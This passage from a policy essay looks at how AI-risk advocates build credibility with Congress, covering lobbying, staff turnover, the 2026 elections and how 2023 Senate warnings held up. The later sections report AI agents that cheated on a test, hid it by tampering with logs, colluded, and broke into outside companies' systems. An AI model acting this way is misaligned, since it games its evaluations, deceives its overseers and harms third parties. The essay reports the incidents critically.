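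The small field experiments with well-connected lobbyists tested belief more directly than the revenue studies did, and found no detectable effect on public support. The revenue studies don't contradict this finding, because revenue would also rise if clients were paying for meetings.

A hired lobbyist can still transfer some credibility to a client. In the earlier example, a recommendation from an aide in another office multiplied the odds that a group was careful by four. Suppose a lobbyist would accept 80 percent of careful groups as clients, but also 60 percent of careless ones because they pay. Then the lobbyist's introduction multiplies the odds by much less:

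0.80 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.33

If the staffer starts out 50 percent confident, that raises their confidence to 57 percent, about as much as one correct claim from the group itself would.

If a lobbyist were more selective and accepted only 20 percent of careless groups, their introduction would count for as much as the aide's recommendation. Lobbyists have some reason to be selective, because they will need the same staffers for their next client and don't want to embarrass them. A staffer who knows this may reasonably assume that the lobbyist has read the client's memo and removed the worst mistakes, but has less reason to assume that the lobbyist can judge whether advanced AI will escape human control.

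### What a new AI group gets

The Center for AI Policy hired this kind of help. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists the outside lobbyists and their former posts:

- Cristina Antelo had been a legal fellow with the Senate Democratic Steering Committee.
- Mark Williams had been chief of staff to two Republican House members and deputy chief of staff to a third.
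- James Fitzella, whose name also appears with a second spelling, had been a senior professional staff member on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debates.
- Marisa Sanchez had no former government post listed.

The lobbyists gave the center connections in both parties, and a former Rules Committee aide could explain how a bill gets to the House floor. The filings list the subject only as issues related to AI and technology. They consist of a registration, third- and fourth-quarter reports, and a termination, so the arrangement was brief. They don't show whom the lobbyists introduced to the center or whether those people became more willing to rely on it.

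The center then relied on its own employees to lobby. Legis1, a service that analyzes lobbying filings, reports that the center spent $77,591 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, all of it in-house. One employee, Brian Waldrip, had more than 16 years of experience in the House, and another, Kate Forscey, had advised Representative Anna Eshoo on technology policy. The center also registered people without such connections, including Jakub Kraus, for whom ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists no government post.

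Former House aides were therefore working for the center in 2024, when the House task force gave catastrophic risk little space in its report. This is only weak evidence against the value of connections, since the aides may have helped in other ways and the center was a small group arguing for an unpopular kind of bill. But it does show that the aides couldn't get the task force to adopt the center's priorities within about a year.

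An employee with connections has some advantages over an outside firm. She works on one subject, so staffers come to associate her with it, and she has more time to learn the technical arguments. An outside lobbyist may represent a dozen other clients and could work for an AI company next year. But a group can hire a firm for a few months without committing to a salary, and a firm can employ former aides from both parties.

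Other new AI groups have used outside firms for longer. The AI Policy Network, which lobbies on the risk of uncontrolled superintelligence and other subjects, hired Skyline Capitol and reported $130,000 across four filings, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. Americans for Responsible Innovation had paid three firms a combined $980,000 by early 2026, according to Legis1. A group with a few large donors can afford these sums, so a newcomer can buy introductions quickly.

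Opponents of AI risk advocates can hire well-connected lobbyists too. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 400 lobbyists who mentioned data centers in their filings in 2025, up from 68 in 2022, and data centers are only one part of AI lobbying. An aide with former colleagues on every side of a bill can't rely on a friendly introduction to decide which side to believe.

A lobbyist keeps the friendships when the contract ends. The center faced the same problem with its employees when it ran out of money and closed in 2025, since Waldrip and Forscey could take their contacts to their next jobs. A new group can reduce this loss by sending its own experts to every meeting the lobbyist arranges and having them answer the follow-up questions. The aide can then judge the experts for herself, and she will have their phone numbers after the lobbyist has moved on.

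## How often staff and members are replaced

Groups that build their own relationships in Congress lose them to turnover, just as hired lobbyists do. An aide who trusts a group can help it only while she has a job where she can act on that trust.

### Time in one job

The Congressional Research Service used payroll records to calculate how long aides had been in their positions as of March 31 of each year from 2006 to 2016. The table gives its figures for the whole period.

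| Position | Median years in post | In post under a year | In post five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| House legislative assistant | 1.2 | 41% | 5% |
| House legislative director | 1.7 | 34% | 12% |
| House chief of staff | 2.8 | 22% | 30% |
| Senator's legislative assistant | 1.5 | 35% | 8% |
| Senator's legislative director | 2.1 | 26% | 18% |
| Senate committee counsel | 1.6 | 36% | 13% |
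| Senate committee professional staff member | 2.3 | 25% | 28% |

Half of House legislative assistants, the aides an advocate is most likely to meet, had been in the job for about 14 months or less. This figure counts only time served so far, so most of the aides went on to stay longer. The count also restarts when an aide gets a new title, which makes a promotion look the same as a departure. The Congressional Research Service found that tenure rose over the decade for senators' legislative directors but not for their legislative assistants.

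The share of aides who have held their post for less than a year is a rough estimate of annual turnover, because if the number of posts stays the same, each new aide replaces one who left. By this measure, about 41 percent of House legislative assistants left the post each year, compared with about 25 percent of professional staff on Senate committees.

Suppose a group briefs 100 aides and 30 percent of them leave their posts each year. After two and a half years, the time a group making one checkable claim a quarter needs to make ten, the share remaining is:

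0.70^2.5 ≈ 0.41

Only 41 of the 100 aides stay long enough to hear all ten claims. At the rates in the table, House legislative assistants, who are the group's most accessible contacts, leave fastest. Only 27 of 100 would hear all ten claims, compared with 36 for House legislative directors, 49 for Senate committee professional staff and 54 for House chiefs of staff.

This formula assumes that an aide's chance of leaving stays the same however long she has been in the job, which is roughly right. It predicts that 30 percent of House chiefs of staff have held the job for at least five years, which matches the actual figure. It predicts 7 percent for House legislative assistants (actual: 5) and 24 percent for committee professional staff (actual: 28).

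Smaller requests require fewer correct claims beforehand. In the earlier example, a moderately risky request needed five, which an advocate could make in 15 months. At 30 percent turnover, 64 of the 100 aides would still be in their jobs by then.

Turnover also varies widely between offices, which an average rate doesn't show. R Street, a think tank, found that some members' offices lose staff unusually fast year after year. If half of all offices lost 10 percent of their aides each year and the other half lost 50 percent, the average would still be 30 percent, but 47 of the 100 aides would remain after two and a half years instead of 41. About four in five of them would be in the stable offices. A group with little time could start with those offices, though it would still need to work with a high-turnover office if the member chairs the relevant committee.

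### More recent figures

The payroll study ends in 2016, and House turnover later got worse. LegiStorm found that staff turnover in 2022 was the second highest since at least 2001, even though the House had raised office budgets by 21 percent and set a minimum salary of $45,000. The worst year was probably 2021, since retention improved by 8 percent in 2022.

LegiStorm's average turnover index for 2025 was 0.72 in the House and 0.29 in the Senate. The index weights departures by salary to compare offices of different sizes and makeup, so 0.72 does not mean that 72 percent of House aides left. The median House chief of staff earned $177,430 that year and the median staff assistant $53,986, so under simple weighting one departing chief of staff would count as much as 3.3 departing staff assistants. LegiStorm also put one representative's index at five times the House average, or about 3.6,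 which is too high to be the share of an office's staff who left.

The year was also unusual because turnover in Republican House offices was nearly 75 percent higher than in Democratic ones. LegiStorm attributes much of the difference to Republican aides who took executive branch jobs after Donald Trump's election. An advocate who knew one of those aides lost a contact in Congress but may have gained one in a federal agency.

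Fewer people now hold the junior House jobs that can lead to a legislative assistant's job. Awan, in *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, counted about 1,883 House staff assistants, legislative correspondents and similar aides in 2016 and 1,574 in 2025, a fall of about 16 percent. House offices increasingly rely on paid interns, and had more than 5,750 interns in 2025. Only 13 percent of interns since 2009 have stayed in the House or returned to it.

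A staff assistant to whom an advocate is kind may be handling technology policy two years later. An intern is less likely to be, because interns usually leave by the end of the academic term. If offices fill more legislative jobs from outside Congress, a larger share of the aides an advocate meets will be new to the institution.

### The 2026 elections

Elections remove many people at once, so departures are less steady than annual averages suggest. The elections of November 2026 were an extreme case. *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats had won 260 House seats by December 4, with two races still uncalled. That left Republicans with 173. Democrats also took control of the Senate, and *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) puts their caucus at 56 of the 100 seats.

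Nearly a quarter of Congress is leaving, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News in *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026). Thirty-seven of the 110 representatives were Republicans who lost in the general election, and 11 members from both parties lost primaries. Another 30 ran for a different office, and most of the rest retired.

About a quarter of the House will be new, though counts differ slightly. *How “wave babies” took over Congress* (Radcliffe and Marriner, 2026) reports at least 109 new House members by mid-November, with at least two more to come from runoffs in Louisiana on December 12. *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction* (Green and Hunter, 2026) reports 21 new senators and 102 new House members, excluding people who had served in the House before. House classes averaged 58 new members between 1998 and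 2016 and have averaged 81 since.

When a member leaves, the personal office closes and all its aides need new jobs. If the 110 departing representatives employed 15 people each, about 1,650 House aides would be looking for work at about the same time. An advocacy group could lose all its contacts in one of those offices through no fault of its own.

Much of this was predictable. By mid-September, DeSilver (2026), in *2026 primary season yields greatest preelection House turnover in over 3 decades*, had counted 74 representatives who would not return, about two-thirds of the eventual total. An advocate could have spent the autumn asking those representatives' aides where they hoped to work next and which colleagues she should meet.

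### What a new majority changes

The majority party fills every committee chair, so a change of control replaces all the chairs at once. The most senior member of the old minority often takes over, and the former chair may stay on as leader of the new minority. A group that has worked with both sides of a committee may therefore already know the new chair's staff.

Each party's committee staff also grows or shrinks when control of a chamber changes. By custom, the House majority gets about two-thirds of a committee's staff budget. On a committee with 60 aides, a change of control would cut the old majority from 40 posts to 20, so half its aides would have to leave regardless of performance, and the new majority would have 20 more posts to fill. The Senate usually divides its committee money more evenly, so the change there is smaller.

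In an ordinary year, committee professional staff are among the longest-serving people an advocate deals with. But the Congressional Research Service warns that a change in committee leadership can end their jobs abruptly. On Senate committees, only 2 percent of minority staff directors had held that title for five years or more. Some of the others probably kept much the same job under a new title when their party won the majority.

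The new majority also takes over the agenda, including committee hearings, markups and floor votes. The Speaker and the Rules Committee largely control floor votes in the House, and the majority leader largely controls them in the Senate. A minority aide who trusts an AI risk group can get its question asked at a hearing but usually can't get its bill a vote. After an election like 2026, the same aide may be able to do both, which makes her trust much more useful to the group even though it hasn't changed.

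AI will have to compete with other issues for hearing time under the new chairs. CBS News expects the change in House control to set up a clash with the Trump administration over oversight and other priorities (*Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, 2026).

Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when majorities are narrow. But with 260 seats, Democratic leaders could lose 42 of their own members and still have the 218 votes that make a majority of the full House. A few House Democrats who care deeply about AI risk will therefore have less power to hold up a bill than in a closely divided House. In the Senate, most major bills will still need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes, so a group needs to maintain its relationships with Republicans.

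### Allies who have left

AI risk advocates have already lost several useful allies. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, worked with senators from both parties on a plan for federal oversight of the most powerful AI models, to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. They introduced it as a bill in December 2024, but it lapsed when the Congress ended a few weeks later. Romney retired then, though the bill's other sponsors stayed in the Senate. Representative Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who had co-chaired the House's AI caucus, retired at the same time.

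Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, publicly turned against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, arguing that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. She resigned early in 2026. Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, joined the Republican Josh Hawley in 2025 on a bill to let people sue AI developers for harm. Green and Hunter list Durbin among the long-serving members leaving after the 2026 elections.

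None of the four left because of AI, so better advocacy would not have kept them. A group can reduce the damage from such departures by having more than one ally. Each new House has recently had an average of 81 new members. At that rate, a representative has about a 19 percent chance of being gone after the next election. If two representatives' chances were independent, the chance of losing both would be about 3.5 percent.

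A wave election removes many members of the same party together, so their chances of losing their seats are not independent. In 2026, 37 House Republicans lost their seats in the general election, while no Democratic incumbent lost to a Republican. A group with two allies in closely fought Republican districts could easily have lost both. It would be less likely to lose both if they belonged to different parties, since a wave that defeats one will probably help the other.

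### What survives when an aide leaves

The 41 percent figure overstates the loss because it counts everyone who leaves a post as gone for good. *Congressional Capacity Brief* puts the average time staff have worked in Congress at 3.1 years. House legislative assistants had held that job for an average of only 1.7 years. The two figures cover different groups, but they fit the common pattern of aides moving from one job in Congress to another.

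If half of the 30 percent who leave their posts each year take another job in Congress, only 15 percent leave the institution each year, and 67 of the original 100 aides still work there after two and a half years. Some will have stopped working on technology, but they can still tell the colleagues who handle it whether the group is reliable.

Some members and aides take their opinions of advocacy groups to new jobs. Several House members won Senate seats in 2026, including Chris Pappas, a Democrat from New Hampshire, and Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming. A group that had earned one of these members' trust would now have it from a senator. Aides who become lobbyists may share their opinions of a group with their new clients.

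A departing aide can also pass her opinion of a group to her successor. In the earlier example, such a recommendation was worth more than a year of quarterly contact, so a group can save much of that time by asking each friendly aide for an introduction before she leaves. It has to ask promptly, because an aide whose boss has just lost an election may have only a few weeks left and be looking for a job.

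Published work outlasts these contacts. If a group posts dated predictions and analyses, a new aide can read in an afternoon the record her predecessor watched build up over two and a half years. She would need some assurance that the group hasn't quietly deleted its mistakes, and an outside archive could provide it. With such an archive, a group with a poor record also can't count on staff turnover to make offices forget it.

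Turnover also forces a group to repeat its teaching, even when introductions preserve its reputation. *Congressional Capacity Brief* reports that about a third of legislative staffers had served for less than one Congress, and that those with more experience knew measurably more about procedure and important policy topics. A new aide may accept that a group is trustworthy and still need an hour's explanation of what a model evaluation is.

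### When a reset helps a newcomer

Staff turnover that hurts an established group may help a new one. Suppose 80 of 100 aides trust the established group and none has heard of the new one. If 41 percent of aides remain after two and a half years, about 33 of those 80 will still be there. The established group's lead will have fallen by more than half without either group doing anything, and the 59 replacements will not yet have formed a view of either group.

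The new House members elected in 2026 may be especially open to advice on AI. Political Wire's *Surprise! You're in Congress!* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the Democratic wave brought "dozens of political unknowns" into Congress, many from races that national forecasters had mostly discounted. Such candidates had little reason to find AI advisers before election day. *House Freshmen Arrive After 2026 Democratic Wave* (McMorris, 2026) reports that members-elect attended sessions at November's orientation on how to hire staff.

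Some new members will arrive with views, however. Radcliffe and Marriner found that 57 percent of the new Democrats and 13 of the 32 new Republicans they had counted so far had held elected office before. Some will have dealt with AI bills in state legislatures and will bring aides who worked on them. New members also hire staff from offices that have closed, who have opinions about the groups that used to visit. Judging by LegiStorm's figures, about 107 lobbyists went to work in government in 2025, and they presumably remember their former clients.

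Building relationships with new members can also bring little long-term benefit. Radcliffe and Marriner found that 60 percent of new House members in their data won at least three more elections in a row. Among those who had never held office and first won in a wave year, only 37 percent did. Junior members also seldom control a committee's agenda. A new advocacy group may win their trust quickly, but many may leave before they have enough seniority to help.

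State legislatures provide some evidence on who gains influence when experienced members leave. Since the 1990s, more than a dozen states have limited how long their legislators may serve. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi, Powell and colleagues, 2006), based on a survey of legislators in all 50 states, found that limits weakened majority party leaders and committee chairs and gave governors and executive agencies more influence over what passed.

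Cain and Kousser's *Adapting to Term Limits* (2004) found that after term limits took effect in California, legislative committees screened out fewer bills and legislators made smaller changes to the governor's budget. Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson's *Implementing Term Limits* (2017), which followed Michigan's legislature for 14 years, found that its members came to rely more on lobbyists and organized groups for information.

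In Strickland's data, former legislators, unlike other lobbyists, tended to have fewer clients where turnover was high. Together with the Michigan result, this suggests that inexperienced legislators need more outside help and that old friendships matter less in deciding who provides it. That gives an opening to a new AI risk group, but also to an AI company with ten times as many lobbyists, which can visit every new office in January.

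A wave election also disrupts Congress less than strict term limits disrupt a legislature. Michigan limited members of its lower house to six years when Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson studied it, so members soon had no long-serving colleague in their own chamber to ask. About three-quarters of the House that meets in January 2027 will have served before, and a newcomer can ask one of them whom to believe about AI.

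The gains for governors and state agencies may have a parallel in Washington. Elections don't replace the analysts at the Congressional Research Service or the Government Accountability Office, and congressional staff already trust these agencies more than most other sources. A new aide who knows nobody in AI policy may well call those analysts first. A group whose technical work has persuaded them could therefore reach that aide through them before contacting her directly.

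## How warnings given to lawmakers about AI have held up

Congress publishes transcripts of its hearings, and witnesses can't quietly delete what they said, so a new aide can check an advocate's old warnings without relying on the advocate's own archive. On July 25, 2023, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warned a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about severe harm from AI. Enough time has passed to check some of what they told senators.

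### Choosing the statements

Anyone who compiles old predictions today knows how they turned out, and could list only the hits or only the misses to suit their view of the advocates. To limit this bias, this section follows a rule and takes its eight statements from the July hearing and from the written testimony that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known critic of extinction warnings, gave the Senate Intelligence Committee on September 19, 2023.

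Each witness has two entries: their forecast tied most closely to a date or recognizable event, and their most reassuring statement about what AI could do. Bengio has only one because he offered little reassurance about the technology. The eighth entry covers the 2024 election because the chair asked all three July witnesses about it.

The rule leaves room for judgment. An opponent might choose Russell's remark that people had "slightly overstated" the threat from Chinese AI instead, because senators still cited Chinese competition in 2026 as a reason not to slow down. With three witnesses on one side and one on the other, the list can't show which side is generally more accurate.

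A statement counts as too vague if two people who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether it came true. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people in every relevant ability.

| Witness (2023) | Statement | Time given | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 25 | Without safeguards, there is a substantial risk that AI could supply all the missing expertise for a large biological attack | 2 to 3 years | Too vague |
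| Amodei, July 25 | Risks from truly autonomous AI are further off, but perhaps not by much | More than 2 to 3 years | Too vague |
| Russell, July 25 | AI needs a kill switch in case it breaks into other computers or copies itself | None | Borne out for break-ins |
| Russell, July 25 | More data and computing power alone are unlikely to produce AGI | None | Too vague |
| Bengio, July 25 | Human-level AI could be a few years or decades away | A few years to decades | Not yet due |
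| All three, July 25 | AI disinformation threatens the next election | November 2024 | Not borne out |
| LeCun, September 19 | AI has limited ability to reason and is quite far from human intelligence | None | Too vague |
| LeCun, September 19 | Releasing AI models openly will help keep the US ahead of its adversaries | None | Too vague |

### The warnings with dates

The biological warning was the most specific. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts found that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI could fill in all of them within two to three years if nobody put safeguards in place. Toward the end of the hearing, he gave the years as "2025, 2026,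 maybe even some chance of 2024", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

The period covered by Amodei's warning is nearly over, and no large biological attack carried out with AI's help is publicly known. This is weak evidence against the warning, because it was about what AI could do without safeguards, and companies have added safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. That is some evidence for the warning, but it comes from Amodei's own company and falls well short of showing that the model could supply every missing step.

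"Substantial risk" could mean 10 percent or 60 percent, so even a perfect test of the technology wouldn't settle whether Amodei was right. The details that would help people check his claim are also dangerous to publish. He offered senators a private briefing, so they could check more of the claim than the public can.

He left the condition about safeguards out of his spoken opening statement, though he came back to it later. A senator who heard only the opening could reasonably have expected the danger by 2026 whatever companies did, and could now judge the warning wrong.

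Amodei thought that risks from "truly autonomous models" would come later than the biological ones, but perhaps not much later. He didn't say how autonomous he meant. If the phrase covers the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026, his forecast was close, if anything slightly too late. If it means systems that can survive without any human help, the risk has yet to arrive.

Bengio's range is so wide that nobody could show it to be wrong for decades. But he singled out five years as a worrying possibility, and senators can check in July 2028 whether it has happened. He also said that by his calculations good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100". Nobody can check that estimate, and putting a number on it makes it sound firmer than it is.

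The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, made Bengio's forecast sound more precise than it was. He said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away and was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Bengio replied that it might take a couple of decades. The correction was useful because an aide who remembers only the chair's summary will blame the witnesses for a deadline that Bengio, at least, had not set.

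The warning about the 2024 election was the most clearly wrong. When Blumenthal asked about immediate threats to the election, all three witnesses named disinformation or deepfakes. Russell said someone could give a system everything known about one person, have it write disinformation for that person, and then do the same "for a million people before lunch".

Some of the AI-generated deception that worried the senators did happen. In January 2024 a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. But nobody has shown that such deception had a large effect on the November election. Researchers may have missed some of the effect, because personalized messages are hard to detect. None of the witnesses had given a probability. Still, the senators had raised the subject themselves, and no witness suggested that the danger might be smaller than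 they feared. Agreeing with a worried chair is easy during a hearing, but a witness who does so can lose credibility later if the harm turns out to be smaller than feared.

### The reassuring statements

LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told senators that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, had "limited abilities to reason", and that a child could learn to fill a dishwasher while AI could not. He didn't tell them that a catastrophe was unlikely, and his examples of misuse were phishing scams and misinformation.

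LeCun's account of AI's limits was a reasonable description of 2023 but a poor guide to the next three years. A senator who relied on it to look ahead would not have expected what OpenAI's agents did in 2026. LeCun never said how long the limits would last, so it would be unfair to call him wrong. The same standard applies to Russell, who told senators that language models had difficulty devising complex plans. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* also warns against complacency about this weakness, because many research groups were trying to overcome it, and a legislator planning ahead needed that warning more than the description.

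The two sides disagreed less about timing than their reputations suggest. In another statement to senators, Bengio wrote that he and his fellow Turing Award winners, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, all put AGI between a few years and a few decades away.

LeCun's claim about open release also lacks a test. If American companies stay ahead, the reason might be open release or something else, such as better chips. Russell's claim about scale has a similar problem. Developers have changed their training methods and also added data and computing power, so nobody can tell how far scale alone would have taken them.

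Five of the eight statements are too vague to score, including both of LeCun's. The witnesses could have avoided this by making predictions that any aide could check on a set date. Amodei, for example, could have predicted that by July 2026 at least one leading AI company would say publicly that its best model, without safeguards, could guide a biology graduate through every step.

### The break-ins of 2026

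OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents, systems that take many steps on their own toward a goal, had left their test environments and hacked other companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) appeared on July 23, two days before the third anniversary of the Senate hearing.

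OpenAI's case was the more serious. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described it to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), he said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

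The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. According to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks that models had begun to collude.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an unsigned article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, explains that OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while an outside vendor had given Claude internet access that it should not have had.

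These events support Russell's warning in some detail. He told senators in 2023 that a kill switch should activate if an AI system broke into other computers. His written testimony also described how a system given a badly specified goal might gather resources, prevent human interference and deceive people about its intentions. OpenAI's agents were supposed to pass a test, found it easier to cheat, and hid what they were doing. But because Russell gave no date, his warning could have been confirmed in any year and never disproved by the passage of time.

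The break-ins don't confirm the larger warnings. Painter described agents breaking into systems and covering their tracks, which is different from copying themselves elsewhere and surviving there. People could investigate afterwards, whereas advocates fear a catastrophe involving systems that nobody can stop. The agents were also taking a hacking test when they hacked the wrong target, so a skeptic can say that a dangerous tool was badly contained. That explanation fits the vendor's mistake with Claude fairly well, but it fits less well for agents that cooperated for days to deceive the people testing them.

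A staffer can allow for this difference by asking how much more likely each event would be if the warnings about losing control were sound. Suppose she is 25 percent confident that they are, and thinks something like the OpenAI break-in had a 60 percent chance of happening by now if they are sound and a 20 percent chance if they aren't. Her confidence should then rise to 50 percent. If the figures for the Anthropic cases are 60 and 50 percent, those cases alone would raise her confidence only from 25 to 29 percent. These numbers are made up, but the two disclosures clearly shouldn't count equally.

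Earlier incidents may have gone unreported. Blumenthal had pointed out in 2023 that AI companies seemed to have no obligation to report such problems, and Senator Andy Kim said at the 2026 hearing that many incidents might never become public. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The apparent lack of incidents in the years before July 2026 was therefore weaker evidence against the warnings than it seemed.

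Amodei's main proposal to lawmakers in 2023 was to require new models to pass rigorous safety tests before release, and Bengio and Russell also supported independent audits or testing. But the 2026 break-ins happened during testing, before any release. A law that required tests without requiring containment of the systems being tested could have left this risk in place.

### From fear to a specific harm

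Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, was one of the first members of Congress to sound alarmed about AI. *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023) opened with a scenario in which autonomous weapons roam the streets and hackers use AI for devastating attacks. In 2024, when he sat on the House's AI task force, he told Politico that maybe people should be scared of the most advanced models, but that to legislate he "would need to know what is the threat or the harm."

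Rep. Ted Lieu may have changed his mind less than his 2024 remarks suggest. An article posted by Lieu's office (2023) described his op-ed as citing risks from self-driving vehicles and facial recognition. In May 2023 he went further and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which García Martínez later showed to British legislators. His 2024 remarks don't show that he had stopped taking the danger seriously. He may have still believed in it without knowing what a law should prohibit. A signature commits a legislator to very little, and advocates could easily have mistaken his for readiness to legislate.

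Lobbying may also have contributed. At the time, IBM, Meta and other companies were telling Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human survival. After months of talks with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the task force, said that his colleagues had become more realistic and that AI's dangers did not include "an army of evil robots".

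Still, Lieu's question was fair, and the best of the 2023 testimony had partly answered it. Amodei had named a harm and a date, and Russell had named a behavior that a law could prohibit. Advocates who asked members to share their fear were leaving out specifics like these, which a legislator could use.

By August 2026 Lieu had joined Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on a bill that would require AI companies to be able to shut down their most advanced models, and Obernolte had cosponsored a bill on catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill closely resembles what Russell had asked for three years earlier. That doesn't show Russell persuaded him, but by then anyone who was asked what harm the law was meant to stop could point to Hugging Face.

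### What members said afterwards

Some of the alarm in Congress came before the break-ins. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April 2026, three months before the disclosures. Several members were worried about Mythos, a model whose use Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether people might be "engineering our own destruction".

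Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told the roundtable, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He also asked for serious federal funding for AI safety research. His forecast has no date, so by the test applied to the other witnesses, it can't be judged yet. It also can't lose him credibility with congressional aides, because they would be dead if it proved wrong.

After the disclosures, lawmakers moved from general worry to questions about a particular event. Fifty-one House Democrats signed two letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations and calling for hearings (Stanciuc 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI. He called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry (Kapko 2026, *Hawley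 probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Blumenthal also sent OpenAI a letter.

Hawley and Blumenthal had also led the 2023 hearing. Before the break-ins, they had already introduced a bill to let Americans sue AI companies, and Hawley responded to the break-ins by again calling for liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." The break-ins gave him better evidence for a position he already held. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Among state legislators, Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York had also sponsored AI safety bills before the break-ins. They joined a colleague from Illinois in calling the behavior a "warning shot" in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

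Other senators took the incident seriously without accepting the advocates' remedy. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government would let rogue agents operate freely when it restricts the internet so tightly. These positions don't depend on whether the 2023 warnings were accurate, so a senator can decide that Russell was right about break-ins and still vote against slowing down.

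### Who got the credit

If legislators rewarded people for having been right early, the witnesses of 2023 should have been in demand after July 2026, and some early warners were. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators from both parties privately on September 16, as The Next Web reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. But Hinton is one of the most distinguished scientists in the field, and senators might have wanted to hear from him whatever he had said in 2023.

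Two of the technical witnesses Liu describes at the public hearing on September 30, Chris Painter and Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn, run organizations that test AI systems from outside the companies that build them. A third, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Only Kokotajlo fits the usual picture of a former insider with a warning. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators they needed reliable facts about "what we have actually observed from AI systems", which is close to what Lieu had asked for in 2024.

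Blumenthal's subcommittee had already held a hearing for insiders on September 17, 2024, before the break-ins. The witnesses included William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*. Current executives have a different kind of access, through meetings with individual senators. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*. Hawley said that Altman had declined to testify in public two months later.

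Invitations are evidence of access, but they only hint at whom senators believed. They suggest that the credit was shared, and that much of the public attention went to people who could explain what had just happened. Painter and Hobbhahn could be useful to senators without having testified in 2023, which is encouraging for a new group with technical skill, but less so for anyone who hopes a correct warning will by itself earn them credit three years later.

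Hobbhahn also told the senators that the leading AI companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, or by about September 2028. He said only that this could happen, but the date falls within the next Congress, when many of the senators who heard him will still be in office and can check the prediction.

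## What money bought for well-funded newcomers

A new organization has no past testimony for an aide to look up, but with a rich enough donor it can open with experienced staff, commissioned research and an office near the Capitol. Several organizations have begun this way, and their histories suggest how much a large budget can shorten the time it usually takes to earn credibility.

### Two think tanks

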